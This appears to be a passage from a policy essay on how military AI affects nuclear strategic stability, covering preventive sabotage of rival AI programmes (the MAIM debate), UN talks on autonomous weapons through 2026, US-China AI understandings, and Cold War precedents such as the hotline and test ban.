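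Such fears are hard to correct. A country that found a way to track submarines would keep it secret to stop its rival from looking for a countermeasure. China therefore couldn't tell from American silence whether the capability existed. Pruet and colleagues add that AI might make discoveries inside a data centre, where outsiders could not observe them. The usual signs of a weapons programme, such as test ranges and prototypes, would then appear later or not at all.

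China's behaviour suggests that fear of such a capability can affect arsenals well before it exists. CSIS reports that Chinese strategists have grown more worried about American non-nuclear weapons, and that China is building 350 new silos. Status and other motives may also explain the silos. But Beijing already describes Golden Dome as a bid for "absolute security", years before anyone knows whether it will work.

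### Attacks on nuclear-related forces in 2025

In two attacks in 2025, conventional weapons reached forces connected with a nuclear arsenal. As far as public evidence shows, AI was not decisive in either.

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service launched small drones from cargo trucks parked near Russian air bases, after 18 months of preparation. CSIS lists 40 aircraft among the targets, including Tu-95 and Tu-22M3 bombers, and cites an estimate that the raid damaged or destroyed up to 70% of Russia's working strategic bombers. American officials' estimates at the time were lower, with about 20 aircraft hit and 10 destroyed. Russia acknowledged damage but said it would repair the aircraft.

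The security service said that some drones switched to AI and followed a planned route when they lost their signal. President Zelensky said that each of the 117 drones had its own pilot. Both statements can be true if AI was a backup, but outsiders do not know how many drones relied on it or whether any would have missed without it. The trucks made the attack a surprise, and the bombers could be found without AI because they were parked in the open.

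Russia answered with conventional weapons. Vladimir Putin told Donald Trump that he would have to respond, and on 6 June Russia fired more than 400 drones and some 40 missiles at Ukraine. Russia's published doctrine allows nuclear use after an attack that would disrupt its nuclear retaliation, but this raid did not come close to doing that, because Russia still had its submarines and land-based missiles. As in the attack on the Armavir radar, the attacker was also not a nuclear power. The same raid by the United States during a crisis would have been much harder for Russia to interpret.

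The other case was the May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan. Perry World House describes it as a rare conventional conflict between nuclear powers, with Indian airstrikes deep inside Pakistan. After gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir, India attacked what it called terrorist sites in Pakistan on 7 May. The fighting escalated, and on 10 May India hit several air bases, including Nur Khan, which is close to the headquarters of the organization that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons.

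The extent to which these were attacks on nuclear forces is disputed. Kimball wrote for the Arms Control Association that India had used autonomous weapons with AI-enabled targeting plans against infrastructure related to nuclear weapons, but gave no evidence. The air bases also have non-nuclear uses, and India denied hitting the Kirana Hills, where analysts suspect Pakistan has stored warheads. The Indian army says it used AI software during the conflict to combine intelligence and assess threats. This is decision support, and does not show that an autonomous weapon chose any target.

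Pakistan struck Indian bases with missiles and drones on the same day. Its prime minister also reportedly called a meeting of the body that controls the country's nuclear weapons, but the defence minister denied this. Whether or not anyone planned a meeting, the reports reminded India and the United States of the nuclear danger. A ceasefire followed within hours. In August, Pakistan announced a new force for conventional missiles, so the conflict did more visible damage to arms-race stability than to crisis stability.

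Both countries that were attacked refrained from using nuclear weapons, which is somewhat reassuring. But neither attack threatened to remove the victim's ability to retaliate, and the inequality predicts the most danger when an attack does.

### Attacking a rival's AI programme

A country that fears what its rival's AI will make possible could attack that AI instead of the rival's missiles. The fear is strongest about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most mental work, and superintelligence, which would far exceed human abilities.

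Here waiting no longer counts as peace without loss. Let L be the loss from being dominated by a rival with superintelligence, r the chance of that happening if nobody interferes, s the chance that an attack prevents it, and A the cost of attacking. Attack looks better when

A < s × r × L

If L is 100 and missile strikes on data centres would do 60 in harm to the attacker, mostly through the risk of nuclear war, and have a 90% chance of working, r must exceed 67% for the strikes to be worthwhile. If a covert cyberattack would do 5 in harm to the attacker and have a 20% chance of working, r need only exceed 25%. These numbers are invented, but they show why sabotage is more likely than bombing.

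Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) based a deterrence strategy on this incentive in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang now leads AI at Meta. They proposed "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, in which states would hold back from seeking sole control of superintelligence because they would expect rivals to sabotage the attempt. Rivals would start with covert interference and cyberattacks, and would physically attack data centres only as a last resort.

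The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) recalls mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, states threaten to stop a rival's AI project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of punishment after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare MAIM to the American campaign against Iran's nuclear programme.

#### The objections and the replies

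Critics first asked what would trigger an attack. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear strike is a clear red line, and AI progress has nothing like it. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at a large fleet of AI systems designing its successors without human involvement. They also argue that deterrence can work with vague lines, since the United States deters severe cyberattacks without defining the exact threshold. Their argument is fair for attacks that everyone can see, but weaker for research inside a company, where AI takes over more of the work each month and a rival has to guess how much people still do.

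A project may also be hard to see or reach. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier AI needs data centres too large and hot to hide easily underground. But Miles Brundage, in the Perry World House volume, thinks that signals visible from outside are unlikely to reveal whether a data centre is doing civilian or military work. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concludes that a sabotage regime is stable only if both sides can see each other's projects well enough and can disrupt them.

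Better security for AI projects could make a first strike more attractive. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if these projects became resistant to hacking, only the threat of missiles would remain. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden their projects so much that rivals see an escalation. This advice is awkward because the weaknesses that would let China sabotage a data centre would also expose it to theft.

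Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argued that the threat of sabotage gives a state little reason to stop its programme, because it loses the programme whether it stops or continues and is sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat can still slow a project by forcing its owner to spend on protection, and can push it towards less dangerous methods. In effect, they accept that MAIM could be useful even if it fails to deter, although they doubt that any state would keep racing despite the threat.

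MAIM's defenders say that critics blame it for a risk of war that any race to superintelligence creates. They are partly right, since governments could attack each other's data centres without a theory about it. But a theory can make such attacks seem more normal. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats.

The deepest disagreement is about L and r. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes that whoever gets AGI first will dominate completely, and that the loser will have no equivalent of a second strike. Fearon thinks nuclear weapons would still protect the loser. He points to North Korea, which is fairly safe from invasion despite having a tiny economy and about 7% of America's population. If he is right, a country that is behind in AI but has secure nuclear forces has much less reason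 to attack. That protection would disappear if AI could also expose the country's submarines and missiles, so the case for preventive attack depends on the same technical questions as the case for a nuclear first strike.

#### Developments in 2026

Rendall and colleagues doubt that governments will start a preventive war soon, because leaders tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not work, and the two leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons. In their view, though, the danger would rise sharply if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Pruet and colleagues likewise find that a lagging country has little motive to attack if AI's benefits arrive gradually, but a much stronger one if they arrive abruptly.

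Public warnings about AI can therefore do harm as well as good. Drawing on a RAND study of preventive attack, Clark (2025) argues in *Import AI 430* that officials who understand powerful AI can prepare for it, but those who believe in it are also more likely to consider war.

American analysts have started to discuss a first strike openly. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington research institute CNAS, recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might stop China from developing AGI. Its author, Jacob Stokes, also wrote that Washington should consider military strikes on Chinese data centres in some circumstances. *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-written OECD notice, reduced this to a plan to stop China reaching AGI first. A Chinese official who read only that notice could easily overestimate how close such an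 attack was.

In 2026, after being attacked, Iran retaliated against the United States by striking three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* predicts that the largest new sites will become high-value targets. The strikes show that data centres are vulnerable, but they provide little evidence on whether MAIM would work, because nothing public suggests that Iran was trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence. They are more relevant to American plans to build advanced AI data centres in the Gulf. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that these plans could put important strategic assets in a volatile region.

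Other proposals try to reduce the motive for attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could reassure rivals, for instance by building respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that its AI systems follow. But a rival would have to trust that nobody would change the rules later. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) instead proposes preparing the United States to withstand whatever AI a rival develops. This approach is more dependable because it lowers L without relying on the rival's promises.

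### How AI could make a first strike less attractive

AI can also raise F and lower q. Better early warning would make surprise harder to achieve, if it avoids the problems with false alarms. The tools used to find launchers could also help their owners hide them, by predicting when satellites will pass and planning routes that look random. Designers could use AI to make submarines quieter and decoys more convincing. In the example of 100 launchers, a defender who cut the attacker's chance of destroying each one from 99% to 95% would reduce the chance of a perfect strike from 37% to 0.6%. Because small improvements in hiding have such large effects, the defender has an advantage as long as it can keep up in AI.

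Surer retaliation would also let more leaders wait out an uncertain warning. Some governments might seek that assurance by automating retaliation, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system. Automation would raise F for an attacker, but a technical fault could then start a war. Better hiding places are a safer way to make retaliation surer.

Verification could lower q by giving each side evidence that the other is not preparing to strike. Rendall and colleagues suggest that AGI could help monitor arms control agreements, and Hendrycks and Khoja want AI-assisted inspections of data centres. An AI inspector could in principle protect a site's secrets by reporting only whether the site complied. Both governments would first have to trust the inspector, and neither would accept software that the other had written alone.

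For nuclear forces, verification and targeting use much the same information. Satellites that can count every mobile launcher for a treaty can also locate every launcher for an attack. The 1991 START treaty got around this problem by letting each side ask the other, a few times a year, to display mobile launchers in the open at their bases, where the requesting side's satellites could count them. For the rest of the year, the launchers could disperse and hide. AI that tracked them continuously would make the count more accurate but would leave them unable to hide.

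## How fast states have negotiated on military AI

START, the 1991 treaty that provided for those displays of launchers, was the first of several that cut American and Russian strategic forces. The last, New START, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had suspended its participation in 2023, citing American support for Ukraine, and stopped sharing data about its forces. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year, but the two governments never reached an agreement on his offer. In May 2026 the conference that reviews the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed final document, as the previous two had.

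Governments are trying to agree on military AI while older nuclear agreements lapse. They have done this mainly through a UN weapons convention, whose members have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, and through talks between the United States and China, mostly at meetings between their presidents.

### Autonomous weapons in Geneva

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a framework to which its members add protocols on particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them, including any military power, can block a proposal, but whatever they adopt has the consent of the countries that make the weapons. In Anews' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021), diplomats warned that a ban would be of little use if only countries without autonomous weapons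 joined it.

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”* (2026), which relays The Guardian. This is true except for a 2003 protocol on clearing unexploded munitions. Countries that wanted to ban cluster munitions did so outside the CCW in 2008.

Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons held their first expert meeting on autonomous weapons in May 2014, an informal meeting with no power to draft anything. They set up a Group of Governmental Experts in December 2016 and agreed on 11 guiding principles in 2019. One of these, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, is that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because responsibility cannot pass to a machine. A review conference in December 2021 could have told the group to negotiate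 a treaty, but Russia, the United States and others opposed this, so the conference let the group continue without a concrete goal. The International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC (2021), spoke of "missed opportunities".

In November 2023 the members gave the group a more definite task: to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group could therefore set out what a treaty might contain without saying that there would be one. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, records that the group was to meet for ten days a year, adopt its report by consensus and finish preferably before the end of 2025. Because Russia objected to the presence of observers at the meeting that set this task, delegates held the whole meeting informally and negotiated its outcome behind closed doors, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting of high contracting parties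 concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes*.

The group used all three years. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said it had spent 30 days in formal session, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It also held informal consultations, but progress was slow partly because the experts seldom met. In March 2026 he told Reuters that states risked being "overtaken by technological developments", as ThePrint reported.

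During one week that March, the number of states ready to negotiate on the chair's draft rose from over 40 to over 70, by the count of WILPF, a women's peace organization. By September it was 76, including 70 of the 128 members, according to Human Rights Watch (2026).

#### The text of September 2026

The experts adopted their elements by consensus on the night of 4 September. The text describes what a lethal autonomous weapon is, which the group had failed to agree on for years. It affirms that international humanitarian law applies to such weapons and that complying with it requires human control and judgement. It restricts systems that cannot comply and lists ways to reduce risk and keep people accountable. The text is not binding, and the experts left open whether a later version should be.

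American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours of the final day revising the text, according to a Washington Post report relayed by IANS in *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*. Each delegation had about ten legal experts, nearly double the number many other countries had. They removed a requirement for people to review targets that AI had identified, and another for weapons to behave in a "predictable" and "reliable" way. Human Rights Watch says references to the design and development of weapons, to ethics and to the traceability of decisions were also removed.

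Some of these losses are smaller than they sound. In den Bosch said the text still requires people to be able to understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect, which keeps part of the idea of predictability. Human review of targets can also fail, as it did at Minab. Traceability may be the most serious loss for relations between rivals, because a government that cannot reconstruct why its weapon fired will struggle to convince another government that the attack was a mistake.

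Members drew opposite conclusions from the text when they discussed it a few days later. Austria said another round of discussion "will not solve any outstanding issues" and asked for a mandate to negotiate. The United States wanted more time to work out how existing law applies, with more sessions each year and subgroups for technical questions. Russia saw no convincing reason for new prohibitions and said each state should decide how to keep control of its own weapons. India wanted to continue deliberating and warned against stigmatizing new technology.

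#### The October vote

In October 2026 the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament and where no state has a veto, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, according to the Straits Times article *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and the abstainers included China, Iran and Saudi Arabia.

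In December 2024, a General Assembly resolution on the same subject passed by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions (Human Rights Watch 2025). Support had hardly changed two years later, but the opponents now included the United States and Israel, which had not voted against the earlier resolution. The comparison is rough because the 2024 resolution set up consultations, while the 2026 one called for negotiations. Neither is binding. Few governments openly rejected negotiations in the October vote, but those few include countries whose consent matters most.

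#### The November conference

The CCW's review conference opened on 16 November but immediately stalled, unable to adopt an agenda because Russia objected to letting observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, take part. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed negotiating a binding protocol and wanted to finish it within a year. The United States had suggested in early October that negotiations take five years, according to Exame's *Conferência da ONU sobre 'robôs assassinos' chega à reta final sem consenso* (2026).

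The members reached a compromise just before five in the morning on Saturday 21 November. The expert group will work through 2027 and 2028 on an instrument about how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. In 2028 it will recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol, according to Anews. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the mandate tells the group to "develop" a text or, in some reports, to "elaborate" one. The conference president described the change in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Reporters disagree about whether the countries agreed to open formal negotiations. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) says that they did, while Khaama Press, citing Reuters, says that they failed to.

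Accounts also differ on who obstructed the talks. In the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press story, activists accuse both Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language, but blame Russia for most of the obstruction that week. ABC Color groups Russia, the United States and Israel together. In the Guardian's account, which Antena 3 and RBC-Ukraine relay, diplomats said that the Russian delegation stalled deliberately and in bad faith, while the Americans looked for wording that everyone could accept. One diplomat told AFP on the Friday that only one delegation still actively opposed opening negotiations, but did not name it.

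These accounts are compatible, because the members disagreed both about whether to negotiate and about whether the result should be binding. By the end, Russia seems to have been nearly alone in resisting negotiations of any kind, but many other states also resisted a binding result. The United States and Israel opposed one, and The Guardian adds South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany to the states that preferred a non-binding agreement. France had said in September that it could accept a mandate to negotiate, which is consistent with this preference because governments can negotiate a non-binding text. If Russia had changed its position, negotiations might have followed in November, but probably not a treaty that the main military powers would sign. China's position is less clear, since The Guardian counts it among the states open to a new protocol, although it had abstained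 in October.

Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Kommersant that Russia, which has a veto, opposes premature prohibitions but not rules as such. He fears that limits meant for "killer robots" would also catch highly automated systems already in service, and wants states to agree on what they are regulating before they set a deadline. His concern is reasonable for air defences, which have fired automatically for decades. But his argument is less convincing since September, when Russia accepted a description of the weapons in question. Campaigners suspect that Russia also wanted to avoid criticism of its alleged use of such weapons in Ukraine.

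Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", but admitted that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. In 2024 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked for a treaty by 2026 (Human Rights Watch, 2024). The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called the new mandate watered down. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, as it had in 2021. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "diplomats are very slow" and that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

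Both reactions have some basis. The group had no concrete goal in 2021, could draft elements in 2023, and now has to draft an instrument. But each step took two or three years, and any member will be able to block the next one in 2028.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Two presidents can reach an understanding in a single meeting, but others have to rely on what their governments publish to learn what was agreed. In November 2023 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that their officials should talk about AI, and the officials met in Geneva the following May. The two presidents made a statement on human control of nuclear weapons in Lima in November 2024, and both governments' accounts of it added that states should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

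Donald Trump and Xi went further at a summit in Washington in September 2026. The two governments agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They also promised faster work on crisis communications between their armed forces, and China's foreign ministry said they would sign a memorandum on it. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), refers to "super intelligence" incidents, using Trump's preferred term for AI in general.

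The channel is only a confidence-building measure. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that nobody has said which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it, or what each side would have to report. It could help a government explain an automated cyber response before the other side retaliated. It would have done less in the spring of 2026, when a chatbot's error nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship, because a government has to suspect a mistake before it can raise it with the other side. Trump also said at the summit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

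Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The account from China's state news agency, Xinhua, was more general. It said that Xi had told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

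| Date | What the two sides agreed or said | Who has made it public |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | People should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments |
| September 2026 | A channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI | Both governments |
| September 2026 | A memorandum on military crisis communications, still to be signed | China's foreign ministry |
| November 2026 | No major military operation without a person involved | Bessent, in an interview |
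| November 2026 | The two countries should keep AI under human control | Xinhua, as Xi's words to Trump |

The evidence for the November understanding comes mainly from one official, Bessent, who described it in two ways. He said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, which would cover a single drone strike, but then spoke only of major operations. Under the narrower version, a commander could order an offensive and leave thousands of later attacks to machines. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the arrangement will work. If Bessent is right, the understanding still goes beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons.

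According to The Guardian, the United States mentioned the Shenzhen talks to delegates in Geneva that same week but still would not accept a binding treaty. Washington seems more comfortable making one rival a promise it can interpret for itself than accepting rules that 127 other countries would help write.

#### Whether the Iran war prompted these steps

Neither government has described the agreements as a response to the Iran war, which began nine months before the Shenzhen meeting. The two presidents discussed Iran in September, but the published accounts of that discussion cover Iran's nuclear programme and tolls on international waterways, and treat AI separately. Bessent did not name an event that had led to the November understanding, and neither government has connected the incident channel with the Chinese ship.

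Geneva offers slightly more evidence of a link. According to Kommersant, calls for a binding treaty became more frequent as armed forces used weapons with AI in and around Iran, Gaza and Ukraine. In August 2026 the UN and the ICRC renewed a joint appeal for limits because the risks "have intensified", Jamey Keaten of the Associated Press reported. But this is evidence of demand for rules, and the November mandate gave those calling for them much less than they wanted. The war didn't determine the mandate's timing either, since members had decided in 2023 that the experts would report to this review conference.

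### Other rules for military AI

Governments can regulate themselves faster than they can negotiate with each other. The US Department of Defense issued its directive on autonomy in weapons in November 2012, eighteen months before the first Geneva meeting. It required commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force, and senior officials to approve most new kinds of autonomous weapon. Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons* notes that the Pentagon kept the requirement for human judgement when it updated the directive in January 2023. But a government can change its own rules just as quickly. Trump ordered another revision in June 2026, and IANS reported that the Pentagon had not released the new version by late September.

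In February 2023 the United States also launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which is not legally binding. More than 50 countries had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. The first draft included a commitment to human control over nuclear weapons, but the version that other countries endorsed in November 2023 left it out.

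The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have lost support. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to action in The Hague in February 2023. A similar number endorsed a more detailed document in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and the United States and China did not. None of these documents was legally binding, so fear of legal obligations does not fully explain the difficulty in reaching agreement.

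In late 2025, more than 110 states in the UN General Assembly supported a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control, but the United States and Russia voted against it. The United States had promised in 2022 to keep a person in the loop, so it evidently objected to the resolution's wording rather than to that principle.

### How fast armed forces are moving

The US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, less than four weeks after the experts adopted their elements. The command would bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. A Pentagon memo obtained for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) sets 1 October 2027 as the date for an initial capability. The command is therefore due to start operating before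 the Geneva experts finish the first year of their new mandate.

The headquarters is not itself a weapon, and many of its drones will presumably have pilots. The plan also needs legislation, but according to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate his existing authorities if Congress does not act. Negotiators in Geneva have no comparable way to get around an objection.

American doctrine has also changed. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting manual but did not publish it. The new edition, which Bloomberg obtained, describes future systems in which AI starts actions while people monitor them. In it, the Pentagon says that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". The Pentagon also acknowledges that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems and calls for guidelines, but the manual does not provide them, according to NDTV's *Pentagon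 Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official responded that a person is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

In the Iran war, US forces reportedly used an Anthropic chatbot as well as Maven to help find targets. Because people approved those targets, this was decision support, which the Geneva text on autonomous weapons would not have covered. Decision support is the most widespread military use of AI, but the Geneva talks, the longest-running negotiation on military AI, largely exclude it.

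The drones used in Ukraine are closer to the weapons the diplomats have in mind. According to RBC-Ukraine, operators there increasingly give a task to a group of drones instead of steering each one, although manufacturers expect people to keep deciding whether to strike. Activists told the Associated Press that drones able to attack independently have already been used in some conflicts, but not widely. Outsiders can seldom check whether a drone acted independently, because a video of a strike doesn't show whether anyone approved it.

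The 2028 date looks late compared with some forecasts of AI progress. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published an update in November 2026 in which all the authors expected AI able to replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow down. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If they are right, the Geneva group will recommend the legal form of its instrument after the technology has changed radically. Armed forces would not absorb such systems at once, as the Perry World House researchers stress, but negotiators in 2027 will still have to write rules for weapons that nobody has yet designed.

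### What the delay might cost

A simple calculation shows why two more years could matter. Let p be the chance of a strategic shock from military AI in any one year, and T the number of years until an agreement. If p stays the same and the years are independent, the chance of at least one shock before the agreement is

1 − (1 − p)ᵀ

From the first expert meeting in 2014 to the end of the new mandate in 2028 is 14 years, and two of those remain.

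| Assumed yearly chance of a shock | Chance over 2 years | Chance over 14 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 13% |
| 5% | 10% | 51% |
| 10% | 19% | 77% |

If the chance of a shock is 5% a year, the chance of one coming before an agreement that takes 14 years is about 51%. Nobody has measured the annual chance, p, and there has been no such shock yet to estimate it from. The 51% applies to the start of the 14 years. Twelve of them have passed without a shock, so someone who accepts the 5% figure should now put the chance of one before the end of 2028 at about 10%.

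A constant p is unrealistic too, because armed forces had far less AI in 2014. Suppose that p was 1% a year until 2026 and is 10% now. The chance over the 14 years is then 28%, and the last two years account for more of it than the first twelve. Delay becomes riskier as the technology spreads, so the slow early meetings may have added little risk, but continuing at the same pace could add a lot.

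The calculation also overstates the benefit of arms control by assuming that an agreement ends the danger. If an agreement instead halved p, from 5% to 2.5%, the chance of a shock over two years would be 4.9% with it and 9.8% without it. Two years of delay would then add about 5 percentage points to the risk, rather than 10. An agreement that changed nobody's behaviour would make no difference, however early it came. A shock could also come from something the agreement does not cover, such as a false alarm in an early-warning system.

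### Whether the rules really lag

Humanitarian law already applies to military AI without a new treaty. It requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions, whatever weapon they use. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions also obliges its parties to review whether each new weapon is lawful. Russia, the United States and Israel hold versions of the view that no new rules are needed and that governments only have to work out how to apply the existing ones.

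The ICRC replies that the existing rules are hard to follow because the user of an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. The October vote suggests that most governments want more specific rules. Even the September text, which the objectors accepted, explains what human control means in practice, which would hardly be necessary if existing law were already clear enough.

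Existing law has a larger gap in relations between nuclear powers. Humanitarian law protects civilians and limits how armed forces fight, but it does not stop a country from using AI to track its rival's missile launchers, which are lawful military targets, or from connecting a prediction program to its early-warning system. A CCW protocol would not prevent these uses either, because members have asked the experts only about humanitarian law and autonomous weapons. The US-China statements come closest of all the measures since 2014 to addressing the danger of nuclear war, but they are among the vaguest.

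Early rules can also misjudge a technology. In 2018 China proposed to the CCW that "lethal autonomous weapons" should cover only systems that nobody can switch off once started, that kill indiscriminately and that learn by themselves in unexpected ways. A ban based on that definition would have missed almost every drone in use today. British doctrine at the time reserved "autonomous" for machines that understand a commander's intent, which would have excluded most of the same weapons. The United States is having trouble with its own definitions, and Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that they need an update. The long talks in Geneva did some good, since the description that experts agreed on in September is broader than the early proposals, and the American delegation praised it as flexible and clear.

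States can accept an imperfect text if they can correct it later. Two presidents can easily revise a joint political statement at their next meeting. CCW protocols are much harder to change, because amending them, like adopting them, requires consensus. Members adopted the convention's rules on landmines in 1980 and did not tighten them until 1996.

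## Agreements that followed crises and disasters

A common explanation for slow talks like those in Geneva is that governments accept serious limits on weapons only after something has gone badly wrong. The usual example is the Cuban missile crisis, which ended on 28 October 1962. Within ten months, the United States and the Soviet Union had signed two agreements about nuclear danger. But both governments had made proposals on both subjects before the crisis, so the dates alone cannot show that it led to the agreements. Better evidence would be a government that refused an offer before a crisis and accepted much the same offer afterwards, with no other obvious reason for the change.

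### The Cuban missile crisis and the hotline

During the Cuban Missile Crisis, President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had no direct line to each other. Time magazine reported the following spring that some exchanges had taken as long as seven hours. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) describes how Kennedy's advisers received contradictory letters from Khrushchev and had to guess what Moscow wanted.

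The idea of a direct link was at least four years old by then. In April 1962 the United States included "rapid and reliable communications" between heads of government in a draft disarmament treaty, and in July the Soviet Union added something similar to its own draft, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Hot Line Agreements*. Both proposals were part of plans for general and complete disarmament, and the Soviet Union would not separate its proposal from the rest of its plan.

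On 12 December 1962, about six weeks after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States proposed a direct communications link with the Soviet Union that the two countries could set up without agreeing on anything else. The Soviet Union accepted on 5 April 1963, the two governments signed a memorandum on 20 June, and the line was working by 30 August. It used teletype rather than telephone. Time reported that Kennedy feared a few heated words over a telephone might lead to war.

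Both governments had wanted a link before October 1962, but they were willing to agree to one as a separate agreement only after the crisis. This is good evidence that the crisis mattered. It probably brought forward an agreement they might have reached eventually.

On the day of the signing, Kennedy called the hotline "a limited but practical step forward" (1963). It did not restrict any weapons, and its value has depended on what leaders said over it. During the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, Washington and Moscow exchanged 20 messages, some of which helped them arrange a ceasefire. In others, Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin threatened military action, and President Johnson responded by moving the US Sixth Fleet closer to Syria. Henry Kissinger later recalled using the line in 1971 "to keep up the pressure" on Moscow.

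### The test ban

Talks on a nuclear test ban grew out of an earlier accident. In March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini atoll in the Pacific, in a test called Castle Bravo. The yield was about 15 megatons, almost double what the designers had predicted, and fallout spread much farther than they had expected. It sickened islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, one of whom died.

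In May 1955 the Soviet Union proposed an end to nuclear testing as part of a wider disarmament plan, but the two sides could not agree on how to detect violations. Instruments could detect tests in the air from far away, but an underground test looked much like an earthquake. The United States and Britain therefore wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, while the Soviet Union regarded inspection as a cover for spying. The history in the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space* describes eight years of deadlocks and a pause in testing that lasted from late 1958 until the Soviet Union broke it in September 1961.

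Before the Cuban missile crisis, negotiators came closest to a test ban in the spring of 1960. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that they had agreed to ban all tests except small underground ones, which they would suspend for a time. They left the number of inspections and the length of the suspension for a summit in Paris. Then, on 1 May, Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the resulting crisis helped to end the chance of an agreement.

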